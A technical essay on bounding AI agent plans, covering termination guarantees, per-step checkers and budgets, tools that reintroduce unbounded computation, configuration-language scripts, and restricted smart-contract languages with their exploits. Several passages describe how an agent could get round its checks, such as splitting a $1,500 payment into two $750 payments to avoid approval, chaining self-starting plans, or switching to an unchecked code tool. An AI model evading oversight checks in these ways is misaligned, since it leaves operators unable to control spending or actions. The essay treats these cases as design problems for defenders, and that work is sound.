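When outcomes have probabilities, the equivalent guarantee is almost-sure termination, which means the program ends with probability one. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that the first *n* attempts all fail is 0.7^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Retrying without a limit therefore succeeds with probability one, after 3.3 attempts on average, but no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

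Retrying doesn't guarantee eventual success, even if every attempt has some chance of succeeding. If the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on, half of all runs never succeed.

Heijltjes (2026), in *Probabilistic Simple Types for Almost-Sure Termination (Extended Version)*, presents a type system that rules such cases out. The type of a program lists its possible outcomes and their probabilities, and a loop must have a fixed, non-zero chance of exiting on each pass. Suppose a payment attempt has these outcomes:

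- paid: 30%
- refused: 10%
- try again: 60%

To find the type of the whole loop, the system removes "try again" and divides the other probabilities by 1 − 0.6. The loop ends with the invoice paid 75% of the time and refused 25% of the time. The division adds up the chances of success on the first pass, the second pass and every later one:

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75

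Programs built only from such choices and loops are equivalent to finite Markov chains, which are state machines with a probability on each move. Their average running time is finite. The full language also has functions that take other functions as inputs, and Heijltjes gives an example program in it that ends with probability one but has an infinite average running time. A simpler example is a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. He goes broke with probability one, but the average number of bets is infinite. Almost-sure termination is therefore a weak guarantee for a company that pays for each step.

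The probabilities in this system cannot depend on a program's input, so it cannot describe a bank where large payments fail more often. To use it for an agent, somebody would also have to estimate the probabilities, and the proof would be only as reliable as those estimates.

### The loop around the agent

Most agents don't stop after one plan. They run it, look at the results and write another:

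```python
while not finished(history):
    plan = write_plan(history)
    if accepted(plan):
        history.append(run(plan))
    else:
        history.append("plan rejected")
```

This loop has the form of Capretta's rule. The history is the value passed from step to step. Each step ends if the model replies and the plan language is total, but nothing limits the number of steps. Without the loop, the agent would be guaranteed to terminate but could not revise a plan after an unexpected result.

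*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed how powerful such a loop can be, even if each step is very simple. A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same answer to the same input is equivalent to a finite state machine. Schuurmans connected one such model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an unlimited external memory. A short program took the next prompt from memory, inserted stored values, sent it to the model and saved any assignments in the answer, such as `x = "1"`. It repeated this until the next instruction was `halt`. To keep this program from doing the real computation, Schuurmans limited its text processing to operations that a finite state machine can perform.

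Schuurmans then wrote prompts that made the system imitate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation when given a description of it. The machine has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, if it reads a 0, it leaves the 0 in place, moves one position to the right and goes to state B. The model had to return the right assignments for 29 combinations of state and symbol, and it did so for all 29 when Schuurmans tested them.

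The model was unreliable outside this narrow set-up. Schuurmans couldn't get it to handle "if, then, else" instructions consistently, and some other models failed altogether. But the result doesn't depend on a capable model. The loop and the memory provide the computing power, so a table of 29 answers could replace the model.

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed the separate memory and the text processing, which they saw as weakening the earlier result. The model adds its output to the end of a growing text and reads that text through a window that moves forward one symbol at a time. With a single prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed to simulate the same universal machine.

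These results limit what a checker can achieve by examining one step at a time. Schuurmans checked every step his system could take, yet no algorithm can tell, for every starting memory, whether the system will halt. An algorithm also can't always tell whether an agent loop of this kind will ever make a payment. Real memory is finite, so in principle a checker could examine every state, but one megabyte of notes has 2^8,000,000 possible contents.

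### What a check of each step can guarantee

A checker that rejects any plan that spends more than $100 doesn't limit an agent's total spending unless the number of steps is also limited. An agent that runs one plan per step can spend $5,000 over 50 steps. If each of those steps can also start a second agent with its own 50 steps and the same cap, the second agents can spend another $250,000.

Some properties do survive repetition. If no single plan can delete a file, no sequence of plans can. In general, a rule survives if it says that no step may do a certain thing and a checker can recognise that thing from the step alone. Other rules depend on earlier steps:

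| Rule | Is checking each plan separately enough? | What the loop has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file | Yes | Nothing |
| No single payment above $100 | Yes | Nothing |
| Total payments of at most $1,000 | No | The amount spent so far |
| Pay each invoice only once | No | A list of paid invoices |
| Get approval before paying | Only if both happen in the same plan | A record of approvals |
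| Never send secret data outside | Not if plans can store data for later plans | Secrecy labels on stored data |
| Finish the task | No | A step limit ensures an end, but not success |

The invoice plan requires the manager to approve payments above $1,000. An agent could still pay a $1,500 invoice without approval by splitting it into two $750 payments in separate plans, each of which obeys the rule. To catch this, the checker needs to know how much the company has already paid towards that invoice.

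If the interpreter keeps a history, it can again enforce such a rule by checking one step at a time. With a budget of $1,000, it stores the amount left, rejects any payment above that amount and subtracts each payment it allows. The agent must not be able to change the stored amount, so the amount cannot be kept in the notes that the model writes. The interpreter also has to check and subtract in one operation, or two agents could both spend the last $100. The stored amount has to survive a restart, or a crash would reset the budget.

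FORGE, the Datalog monitor described earlier, works on this principle.

### A formal limit on the loop

In *λ_A*, Liu (2026) builds a step limit into a formal language for describing agents. The construct fix_*n* runs a loop body with a limit of *n*. The body receives the current state and a reference to the rest of the loop, which has a limit of *n* − 1. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns the current state. Liu proves that the loop ends within *n* passes if every model and tool call ends. Liu also checked the proofs of the language's main properties with the proof assistant Coq.

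The limit of *n* passes depends on each pass continuing the loop at most once. The typing rule doesn't enforce this, so it would accept a body that runs the rest of the loop and then runs it again on the result. The loop would still end, but with a limit of 20 it could make 1,048,575 passes. Ordinary agent loops continue only once per pass, so the limit holds for them.

Liu also derives a cost limit of *n* times the cost of the most expensive call, which gives $0.20 for 20 steps at $0.01 per call. But each pass normally makes one model call and one tool call, and when Liu tests the formula on real runs, the predicted maximum for 20 steps is 40 calls. The research agent in that test made 15.

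### How 835 public agents stop

Liu also collected 835 agent configurations from GitHub. These are files that name an agent's model, instructions, tools and limits. A checker derived from λ_A found at least one error in 786 of them (94.1%), and Liu calls these structurally incomplete. The most common error, in 483 files, was a missing `terminate` tool, which a model calls when it has finished.

This doesn't mean that 94.1% of the agents were broken, because many developers put part of an agent's logic in Python code next to the configuration file. More than half of the files came from CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, where developers define the tools in Python and the framework decides when a task is complete. Liu examined 50 of the reported errors in files from other frameworks and found that 23 were false alarms, because code or settings elsewhere supplied the missing part. A second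 checker, which also read the Python code, recognised 22 of those 23.

Liu then changed the first checker to take account of how the frameworks stop their agents. The 483 files without a `terminate` tool fell into these groups:

| How the agent stops | Files |
|---|---|
| The framework handles it | 300 |
| Only a maximum number of steps | 95 |
| No mechanism found | 88 |

The last group, about 11% of all 835 files, is a better estimate of how many agents risk running forever. Even this may be too high, since a project's own Python code could contain a limit that the checker didn't detect.

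In a survey of 663 raw configurations, Liu found six alternatives to a `terminate` tool and describes them all as functionally equivalent. They differ in an important respect, though, because some of them work only if the model cooperates:

| Mechanism | Does it end the loop if the model never signals that it has finished? |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | Yes |
| Maximum number of conversation rounds | Yes |
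| End point in a workflow without cycles | Yes |
| Agreed phrase in the model's output | No |
| Completion logic inside the framework | Depends on the framework |
| Ban on handing tasks to other agents | No; a single agent can still repeat itself |

The `terminate` tool also depends on the model, so an agent that relies on it needs a step limit too.

A step limit may stop an agent mid-task, and whoever started the agent needs to know when that happens. Under Liu's formal rule, a loop that reaches its limit returns its current state in the same form as a finished answer, although the paper's overview describes a loop with a limit of zero as stuck. An invoice agent that stopped this way after 20 of 40 payments would appear to have finished. The fuel evaluator avoids this problem by returning `OutOfFuel` with the rest of the plan.

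## Computation that moves into tool calls

A restricted language limits the plan, but most of an agent's work happens inside its tools. The interpreter treats a tool call as one step, whether the tool reads a single record or computes for a week. If a plan makes *n* calls and the tools do work *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the whole run costs

total work = the plan's own steps + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

The language limits the plan's own steps, and also *n* if collections have a maximum size, but it doesn't limit any *w*. The eBPF program that ran for 800 seconds looped inside a kernel function, `bpf_loop`, and any tool can likewise contain repetition that isn't visible in the plan.

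In 1939, Alan Turing described a similar arrangement, in which a machine could query a black box, called an oracle, and receive each answer in one step. What such a machine can compute depends on both the machine and the oracle. Likewise, a plan language gains whatever computational power its tools have, including power that its designers deliberately left out of the language.

### Tools by the computation they allow

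The relevant measure is how much computation the planner can request through a tool's arguments. A bank's payment system may contain millions of lines of code, but a planner cannot program it through `pay(supplier, total)`.

| Kind of tool | Call in the invoice plan | Does the run still end? | What a checker can still establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | `get_order(17)` | Yes, if the service replies | Everything it could before |
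| Query or pattern | `search(pattern, text)` | Depends on the query language | What the tool may read or change, but often not how long it takes |
| Code | `run_python(text)` | No guarantee | Only what the sandbox forbids |
| Another model | `ask_model(question)` | Yes, if the reply has a maximum length and the model has no tools | The form of the reply, but not its content |
| Stored data and new plans | `start_plan(text)` | This plan ends, but a chain of plans may not | The effects of this plan alone |

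Some regular expressions can take a long time to match, even on short inputs. A planner might use `^(\d+)+$` to test whether an invoice number contains only digits. If the number has 30 digits followed by a stray letter, many regular expression engines try every way of dividing the digits into groups before reporting a failure. There are 2²⁹ ways, or about 537 million, and each additional digit doubles the count. A recursive SQL query can be worse because it may never end.

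A code tool brings back whatever the language removed. Suppose the planner has no `eval`, but it needs the value of a total that a supplier wrote as "12 * 85.50":

```python
total = run_python(invoice.total_text)
```

For this supplier the line returns 1,026. If another supplier's text contains an endless loop, the line never returns. The checker can confirm that the plan makes one call here, but it cannot determine what the call will do, because the text arrives only when the plan runs. A sandbox without access to the bank would at least prevent code in the text from making a payment.

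Calling another model is safer if that model can only return text, as in SPA. A model with its own tools is a second agent, and a single call to it may trigger thousands of other calls.

Tools that start plans can produce endless repetition from plans that all end:

```python
def main():
    if pay("Acme", 150000) != "paid":
        start_plan(PAY_ACME)
```

Here `PAY_ACME` is a stored copy of this plan. The plan has no loop or recursion and makes at most two tool calls, so it passes a termination check every time. But if the bank never recovers, each plan starts the next one forever. A total language cannot express its own interpreter, but the plan can still repeat because the interpreter is available as a tool. Even a tool that only saves notes can have a similar effect if a loop outside the plan reads them back, as Schuurmans' work on external memory showed.

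A tool's category can also depend on what receives its output. An email tool looks like a fixed function, but if another agent reads the mailbox, a message can start a new plan.

### Scripts inside configuration languages

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in configuration languages, which describe a desired result, such as a set of servers, in a restricted format. Many also let users insert ordinary scripts.

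HashiCorp's Terraform reads a description of servers and networks and previews the changes it would make. Users attach scripts, called provisioners, when Terraform's plug-in for a service lacks a feature or when a new machine needs software or data before it can work. *The Essential Deployment Metamodel* (2019) gives the example of a provisioner that installs a web server on a newly created machine. In *Provisioners*, HashiCorp calls them "a measure of pragmatism" and explains that the preview cannot include their actions because a script could do anything.

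If a provisioner fails while Terraform is creating a machine, Terraform cannot determine how far the script got, so on the next run it destroys the machine and builds another. A payment cannot be undone and repeated in this way. In a newer guide, *Perform post-apply operations*, HashiCorp tells users to exhaust all alternatives before using provisioners. Version 0.15.0 removed the provisioners for four specific products, including Chef and Puppet, but kept those that run arbitrary commands.

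CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, has custom resources for services it doesn't support. For each custom resource, it sends a request to a function the user has written and waits for a response. If none arrives, the deployment fails after an hour by default.

Bazel users write build files in Starlark, so evaluating the files should terminate. But the files describe commands, such as calls to compilers, which Bazel then runs as ordinary programs. If a program has no Bazel rule, users can call it with `genrule`, which runs any shell command.

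The best counts of embedded scripts come from GitHub Actions, a service that runs tests and other automated jobs for software projects. Users describe the jobs in workflow files written in YAML, a text format for structured data. Each step in a job usually either runs shell commands or uses a packaged component called an Action. In *On the GitHub Actions Language*, Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Decan and Mens (2026) found shell commands in 77.2% of 171,194 workflow files. The files contained about 716,000 shell steps and 789,000 Action steps, so 48% of these steps were scripts. An earlier count, cited in *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), is similar, with Actions in 51.1% of steps.

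Many of these scripts may be very short. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues give an example that is just `npm test`, but that command runs whatever tests the project defines. Actions are no easier for a checker to analyse, because each one is itself a program.

There seems to be no similar count for Terraform. *TerraDS* (2024), a collection of 279,344 Terraform modules, indexes their resources and plug-ins but not their provisioners. Researchers could count the provisioners using the source code in its archive.

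### Agents in unfamiliar languages

People add scripts when a restricted format makes a task difficult. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, observed similar behavior in AI agents. They gave six coding agents 80 short problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list, in each of four obscure languages. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the interpreter can read in several directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

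The agents could edit files, use a command shell and test their programs any number of times. A problem counted as solved if one of at most three submissions passed all six hidden tests. The best agent, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems across the four languages, and the worst, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to add two numbers with 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python library that tracked the memory cells, used it to generate 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and passed. It reused the library for later problems.

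Sharma and colleagues then specified which language the agents could use for generators, or banned generators altogether. The two agents solved this many of the 80 Brainfuck problems:

| Agent | Generator in Python | Generator in JavaScript | Generator in Rust | No generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 63 | 55 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 79 | 77 | 79 | 29 |

The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' shell access. This may also have taken away other aids, such as test scripts, so the lack of generators may explain only part of the drop.

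Weaker agents benefited more from working code than from advice. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the strategy, it still solved only 12 Brainfuck problems. Adding a library of general helper functions raised that to 64. GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, but Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. Designers of an unfamiliar plan language might therefore do better to supply reusable components than longer instructions. Soteria provides similar evidence, since its reusable sub-plans made it easier to write plans that passed its checks.

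The study is only indirect evidence about restricted plan languages, because its languages are awkward to write but not computationally weak. Brainfuck, for instance, is Turing-complete if its memory is unlimited. A model that knows Python would also have less trouble with Starlark, so it might have less reason to write a generator.

The agents also ran their generators before submitting anything, and the hidden tests judged the generated code. An invoice agent doing the same would write a Python program that prints a plan. The checker would still examine every line of that plan, so its guarantees would hold even though Python is Turing-complete. But the plan could be much harder for a person to review. Opus's generated program was 13 times as long as its handwritten attempt. The guarantees would weaken only if the plan left computation to a tool at runtime, and the study did not test how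 often agents do this.

### Convenience and intent

Nothing in the study suggests that the agents were trying to avoid a check. The instructions didn't mention generators, and in the main experiment the system accepted generated code. A generator was also useful because it could keep track of memory positions that are easy to lose in raw Brainfuck. In a separate session with looser rules, Opus wrote, "Let me write a Python BF generator to handle this and future problems." Human developers use generators too. In the survey of GitHub Actions users, one respondent wrote that a separate tool often generates their team's workflow files.

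The researchers enforced their ban by removing the shell, so the study cannot show whether agents would obey a ban they could break. An experiment could test intent by giving agents two equally convenient tools, adding a check to one, and measuring whether the agents switch to the other.

A code tool weakens a plan's guarantees whatever the agent's reason for using it, but the right fix depends on that reason. If agents use the tool because the plan language lacks a feature such as arithmetic, designers can add that feature, but if agents use it to avoid a check, designers have to restrict the tool itself.

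### Restricting, describing and metering tools

**Narrow tools.** A tool called `pay_invoice(number)` lets a plan choose which invoice to pay, but the tool looks up the account and the amount itself. A tool that evaluates only arithmetic can replace `run_python` for the suppliers' totals. Narrow tools preserve most of what a checker can establish about a plan, but a company needs more of them, so the planner has a longer list to read. Tasks nobody foresaw will fail until somebody writes another tool. In this situation, HashiCorp advises using a script as a temporary workaround and asking for the missing feature.

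Software can help replace scripts with narrower operations. *Dozer* (Horton and Parnin, 2022) converts shell commands for Ansible, which configures machines through modules for particular jobs, such as installing a package. Ansible also has a module that runs any shell command (*The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool*, 2025). Dozer records the requests a command makes to the operating system and looks for modules that make similar ones. It then runs the command and each candidate replacement on identical test systems, and picks the candidate whose changes are most similar to the command's. Dozer compares them only in these test runs, so the command and its replacement could still behave differently on another machine.

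**Total tools.** If every tool always returns and no tool can start another plan, the whole run is guaranteed to end as long as the plan itself does. A company can write its own tools in a total language, or use Datalog for searches. To match text patterns, it can use an engine such as Google's RE2, whose running time for a given pattern grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but RE2 doesn't support patterns that refer back to text they have already matched. The company can't rewrite its bank's software or a commercial language model, so for those it can only add a time-out, which guarantees that the plan gets some answer.

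**Declared contracts.** A contract states what a tool may do, in a form that a checker can use:

```
pay(supplier, amount)
  requires:        supplier is approved, amount <= 5000
  changes:         bank balance, by at most amount
  returns:         paid, refused or unavailable, within 30 seconds
  safe to repeat:  no
  starts plans:    no
```

The simplest contracts give only the types of a tool's arguments. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) compares the modules of Ansible, a tool for setting up machines, to library functions because each has named arguments with fixed types and meanings. *Rehearsal* (2015) also describes effects, by translating configurations for Puppet, a similar tool, into a small language of file operations. A checker can then determine whether a configuration always gives the same result and whether applying it twice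 is harmless. An agent that retries failed calls likewise needs to know whether calling `pay` twice is harmless.

Someone has to write and maintain these descriptions. *Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code* (2024) presents a tool that calculates bounds on how heavily a CloudFormation template will use its resources. The tool models 12 resource types and omits another 22 as irrelevant to data flow. The paper's dataset contains 1,062 templates with an average of about 22 resources each, but only 457 have three or more resources that the tool can model.

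A contract can also be wrong, and any proof that relies on it will then be wrong. For `run_python`, the only accurate contract is that it may do anything its sandbox allows. Similarly, Bazel requires each build command to declare the files it reads and creates, and it can run the command in a sandbox that hides undeclared files.

The interpreter can count a tool's work against the plan's own fuel allowance. Suppose the Acme plan starts with 100 units of fuel and each tool call uses one. Each plan in the chain makes two calls, one to attempt the payment and one to start the next plan. The chain stops after 50 attempts if all the plans share the same 100 units, but it never stops if each new plan gets its own 100.

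When a tool runs on a company's own machines, the company can measure the tool's work, deduct it from the plan's fuel, and stop the tool if it exceeds its share. Outside services rarely report how much work they do, so the interpreter has to deduct fuel based on the call's duration or price. If the fuel runs out during a payment, the interpreter can stop waiting for the bank, but it cannot make the bank stop processing the payment.

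## What non-Turing-complete smart contract languages achieved

Programmers have used restricted languages to control real money since Bitcoin began in 2009. Their smart contracts run on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. A contract holds money and releases it when someone meets its conditions.

Smart contracts are a severe test for a programming language. Anyone can publish one, so the computers that run it need protection against malicious authors. Payments are automatic, and usually nobody can reverse a mistaken one. Attackers can study the code for as long as they like. *The Next 700 Smart Contract Languages* identifies handling money transfers as a feature that sets contracts apart from ordinary programs, and an agent that pays invoices also has this feature.

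### What four languages leave out

| Language | Left out | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Script | Loops, and later multiplication and other operations | Every program ends, and a simple count limits the expensive steps |
| Simplicity | Loops, recursion and types with infinitely many values | Limits on time and memory, calculated before the program runs |
| Clarity | Recursion, open-ended loops and the compiler | A maximum cost for each call, and published source code that runs as written |
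| Vyper | Recursion, open-ended loops, inheritance and inline machine code | Contracts that are easier to audit |

When somebody spends bitcoins, every computer in the network runs the short program that sets the conditions for spending them. Most of these programs check a digital signature, which is the slowest operation available. Bitcoin counts the signature checks in advance and rejects a program that has too many. *Benchmarking Bitcoin Script Evaluation for the Varops Budget* (2025) calculates that a block, or batch of transactions, can hold at most 80,000 checks, which together take a modern processor one to two seconds.

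Counting only one kind of operation is enough only because the others do so little. *Simplicity* (O'Connor, 2017) explains that Bitcoin's creator disabled many operations and that almost all programs now follow a few templates. One disabled operation joins two pieces of data, so a program that alternated copying and joining could repeatedly double the length of a value without a loop. The 2025 work measures operations for a new budget, and how much of the budget each operation uses depends on the length of its inputs.

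### Calculating a limit in Simplicity

Simplicity builds programs from nine basic combinators. This one turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0:

```
not = comp (pair iden unit)
           (case (injr unit) (injl unit))
```

`pair iden unit` pairs the input with an empty value, because `case` takes a pair. `comp` passes that pair to `case`, which returns 1 if the input was 0 and 0 if it was 1.

A checker finds the memory limit by adding up the space for the input, the output and any intermediate values. The input and output take one cell each. `comp` also stores the pair, which takes one cell because the empty value needs no space, so the program never uses more than three cells. For `case`, the checker counts only the branch that needs more memory, as it would for a branch in an invoice plan.

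Larger programs reuse the same parts many times. O'Connor's version of a step in SHA-256, a standard method for producing digital fingerprints of data, has 3,274,442 combinators when written out in full, but only 1,130 distinct parts. The checker analyses each distinct part once. If each of 50 definitions used the previous one twice, the program would need over a quadrillion steps to run, but the checker could calculate this in about 50 steps and reject the program.

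Running all those combinators one at a time would be slow, so Simplicity interpreters can replace known expressions with fast built-in code, called jets, which must give exactly the same results. O'Connor also used the proof assistant Coq to prove that his SHA-256 program matches a reference version.

Simplicity took eight years to reach users. According to Blockstream's *Simplicity Launches on Liquid Mainnet* (2025), it is now live on Liquid, a separate network linked to Bitcoin. It was not available on Bitcoin at launch. CryptoSlate's *Blockstream enables smart contract programmability on Bitcoin via Simplicity on Liquid Network* lists a Bitcoin test network as the next goal and describes SimplicityHL, a more readable language that developers can translate into Simplicity.

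### An invoice contract in Clarity

Clarity is the contract language of Stacks, another network linked to Bitcoin. Its specification, *SIP 002 Smart Contract Language*, bans recursion and allows repetition only through `map`, `filter` and `fold`, which go through a list. This contract pays up to 40 invoices:

```lisp
(define-private (pay-one
    (invoice {supplier: principal, amount: uint}))
  (stx-transfer? (get amount invoice)
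                 tx-sender
                 (get supplier invoice)))

(define-public (pay-all
    (invoices (list 40 {supplier: principal, amount: uint})))
  (ok (map pay-one invoices)))
```

`principal` is the type for an account, and `tx-sender` is whoever made the call. The number 40 is part of the list's type, so the network rejects a longer list before any payment. If *c* is the cost of starting the call and handling the list, then

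cost of `pay-all` ≤ *c* + 40 × maximum cost of `pay-one`

The limit applies separately to computation, the number of reads, the size of reads, the number of writes, and the size of writes. Hiro's *Estimating contract costs* lists the limit per block for each. For example, if one payment makes at most two writes, 40 payments make at most 80.

Stacks' *Understanding Clarity's Decidability* claims that a call to a Clarity contract cannot run out of gas halfway through. But the network still measures costs while contracts run, according to *More Accurate Cost Functions for Clarity Native Functions* (2021). The first cost figures were deliberately set too high, which kept transactions out of blocks that had room for them. Hiro's *Clarity Benchmarking* (2024) reports that new measurements raised average block capacity by 300%.

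Vyper is a Python-like language for Ethereum and, like other Ethereum languages, relies on gas. A Vyper contract can have only bounded loops, but it can call a contract in another language that loops forever. Vyper's designers put more weight on readability. *A Security Reference Architecture for Blockchains* (2019) also mentions Vyper's strong typing and automatic overflow checks.

### How many contracts need Turing-completeness

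In 2020, Jansen and colleagues published a study of whether Ethereum contracts need a Turing-complete language. They identified the control structures in each contract and sorted the contracts by the computing power those structures usually require. HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non-Turing Complete* gives the sample as 53,575 contracts and reports these results:

| Control structure | Share of contracts |
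|---|---|
| `for` loops | 24.8% |
| Recursion | 3.6% |
| Structures that usually need a Turing-complete language | 6.9% |
| Total | 35.3% |

HackerNoon, which promotes a rival restricted language, emphasises the 6.9%. Rautenberg and Rezabek (2022), in *A Case Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts*, treat the total as an upper limit. Neither figure shows what the contracts need, because a `for` loop in Solidity, Ethereum's main language, can run forever, and a programmer can often replace an open-ended loop with a bounded one. Rautenberg and Rezabek also point out that the count gives every contract equal weight, although many simple contracts might depend on one complicated contract. Gas also makes long loops expensive, so developers already had a reason to avoid them.

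Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts* that about one in five of the 22,685 Solidity contracts they studied had a loop. The share rose to four in five for contracts of 500 to 1,000 lines, and almost every longer contract had one. The overall share therefore understates how often large projects use loops.

Most of the loops were simple. About 88% worked through a collection, and fewer than 5% contained another loop. Mariano and colleagues designed a small language with operations like `map` and `fold`, built a tool to rewrite loops in it, and tested the tool on 1,220 loops. It summarised at least 56% of them, and 81% of those summaries matched the original loop exactly.

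But only 18% of the loops had a constant limit. The other limits depended on a value such as the current length of a list. To move these loops to Clarity, developers would have to choose a maximum size for each list, even where the loop's structure already fits the language.

### Bugs that disappeared

Clarity rules out failures caused by looping over a list that can grow without limit. GovernMental, a gambling contract on Ethereum, had to clear its list of participants before it could pay the winner. The list grew so long that clearing it would have taken more gas than a block allowed. A Clarity contract can loop only over collections with a declared maximum size. It can store an unlimited table, but each user has to update or withdraw their own entry.

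Clarity also bans reentrancy, in which one contract calls another and the second calls back before the first has finished. Suppose a contract owes a customer $100. It sends the money and then sets the customer's balance to zero. If the customer is also a contract, its code can run when the money arrives and request another withdrawal. The balance is still $100, so the first contract pays again. An attacker used this method in 2016 against The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum.

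Clarity is safer against that attack because its designers removed callbacks. HackerNoon blames the attack on Turing-completeness, as do Rautenberg and Rezabek, but that diagnosis is too broad, because a single callback is enough to collect the money twice. A language that limited callbacks to a depth of two would guarantee termination and still allow the theft. Banning callbacks would prevent it, even in a Turing-complete language.

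Blockstack's *Introducing Clarity, the Language for Predictable Smart Contracts* says that Clarity's type checks also prevent mistaken type conversions and the use of uninitialized values. Those protections don't depend on limiting loops either.

### Losses in restricted languages

The ALEX exchange on Stacks lost millions of dollars on June 6, 2025, although its contracts were written in Clarity, which has no open-ended loops or reentrancy. The exchange let anyone list a new token. According to Halborn's *Explained*, an attacker created a token with a malicious transfer function, set up a trading pool for it, and got ALEX to give the token's contract access to the exchange's vault. Reports of the loss range from $8.3 million to $16.18 million.

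ALEX blamed Stacks, saying that the attacker passed the listing check by citing a failed transaction and that the contract had no way to detect the failure (ForkLog, 2025). The Stacks Foundation's *Statement Regarding ALEX Incident on June 6th, 2025* (2025) quotes a core developer who rejects this claim. Halborn calls the root cause a failure of access control. Even if ALEX is right that the contract could not detect the failure, the error was in the exchange's logic, because its contract relied on evidence it could not verify.

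The security firm CoinFabrik had audited the listing feature in February 2025, according to a copy of ALEX's statement on LunarCrush, but the audit didn't prevent the loss. Rekt News' *AlexLab* reports that ALEX had also lost $4.3 million a year before the attack, when somebody obtained a private key. No contract language can distinguish a thief who has the right key from the owner.

The invoice contract above also has a logic error. If the account can cover only the first 30 invoices, the other ten transfers fail, but `pay-all` still returns `ok` with a list of individual results. A caller who checks only for `ok` will think the contract paid all 40.

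In the Vyper attacks of July 2023, by contrast, the contracts' source code asked for the right protection. Vyper lets a developer mark functions with `@nonreentrant("lock")`. Functions with the same lock name should share one lock, so that no caller can enter one while another is running. OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* shows that the compiler gave each function a separate lock:

| Function | Lock it checked |
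|---|---|
| `add_liquidity` | Storage slot 0 |
| `remove_liquidity` | Storage slot 2 |

An attacker could withdraw money through `remove_liquidity`, which locked slot 2, and call `add_liquidity` when the payment arrived. That function checked slot 0, which was open, so it ran with balances that the contract had only partly updated. According to the OSV advisory (2023), a contract was vulnerable only if it also called untrusted code before updating its records.

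A reviewer reading the source would have seen a correct lock. Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, estimates that attackers took $70 million and that friendly hackers cut the loss to about $52 million by using the same fault to rescue funds. Vyper's developers acknowledged that they had fixed the fault in a later version without realising its effect on existing contracts, and that they hadn't explicitly warned the affected projects.

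The network interprets Clarity source code directly, which avoids compiler faults, but an interpreter can have faults too. *Clarity 5 (and epoch 3.4)* fixes a signature check that processed its input twice and a function that could crash on empty input because its execution cost calculation failed.

These losses don't show whether restricted languages are safer overall. A fair comparison must account for how much money each language's contracts hold, how long the language has been in use and how many people are trying to attack it.

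### Work done outside the contract

Restricted contracts often check an answer computed elsewhere. A Bitcoin user's computer signs a transaction, and the network only verifies the signature. In a discussion published by Blockstream, its chief executive Adam Back describes Simplicity as "verification only". BitVM, a 2023 framework, applies the idea to complex computations on Bitcoin, according to *Adam Beck’s Blockstream Unveils Bitcoin-Powered, Liquid Network-Based Smart Contracts*.

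An agent's plan can divide the work in the same way, with a tool searching for an answer and the plan checking it. Suppose a customer makes one bank transfer that covers several of 40 outstanding invoices. There are about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, but once a tool suggests one, the plan needs at most 40 additions to check that it adds up to the amount transferred. The tool can use any method and doesn't have to be trusted. However, the check can't confirm which invoices the customer meant to pay, since two combinations could have the same total.

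Facts about the outside world, which contracts get from services called oracles, are harder to verify. Rautenberg and Rezabek give the example of a faulty tyre sensor that triggers an emergency call. An agent has the same problem with nearly every tool reply.

Repetition can also happen across transactions. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) shows that a chain of transactions can be Turing-complete even if each transaction runs without open-ended loops. Such a chain is much like an agent loop that keeps starting plans.

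### Adoption and effort

*Dissecting Smart Contract Languages* (2023) classifies 54% of the languages it surveyed as Turing-complete. Restricted designs are therefore common, but the survey counts languages, not the contracts written in them. Mariano and colleagues call Solidity the most popular contract language. Stacks says that researchers have proposed restricted subsets of Solidity, but that there is no agreement on which to use and they are not widely used. Digital Asset described its contract language, DAML, as deliberately not Turing-complete in 2016, but by 2020 the DAML manual covered recursion.

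No controlled study seems to have compared how long developers take to write the same contract in Clarity or Vyper and in Solidity. Solidity's popularity could save developers time because it gives them more examples and tools. The low adoption of Clarity and Vyper is therefore weak evidence that their restrictions make programming harder.

### What carries over to agent plans

A contract's author can spread the cost of checking it over many uses. If an audit costs $50,000 and people call the contract a million times, the audit adds 5 cents per call. A plan for one batch of invoices would bear the whole cost of an audit, so its checks must be automatic. Human audits make more sense for the interpreter, the tools and any reusable sub-plans. The Vyper fault is a reason to audit the interpreter first, since one mistake there can affect every plan.

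Attackers also have more time to find flaws in contracts than in plans. A flawed contract can remain in public view for years, whereas a plan may run once without an outsider ever seeing it. But an agent that writes a new plan for every task can make a new mistake each time.

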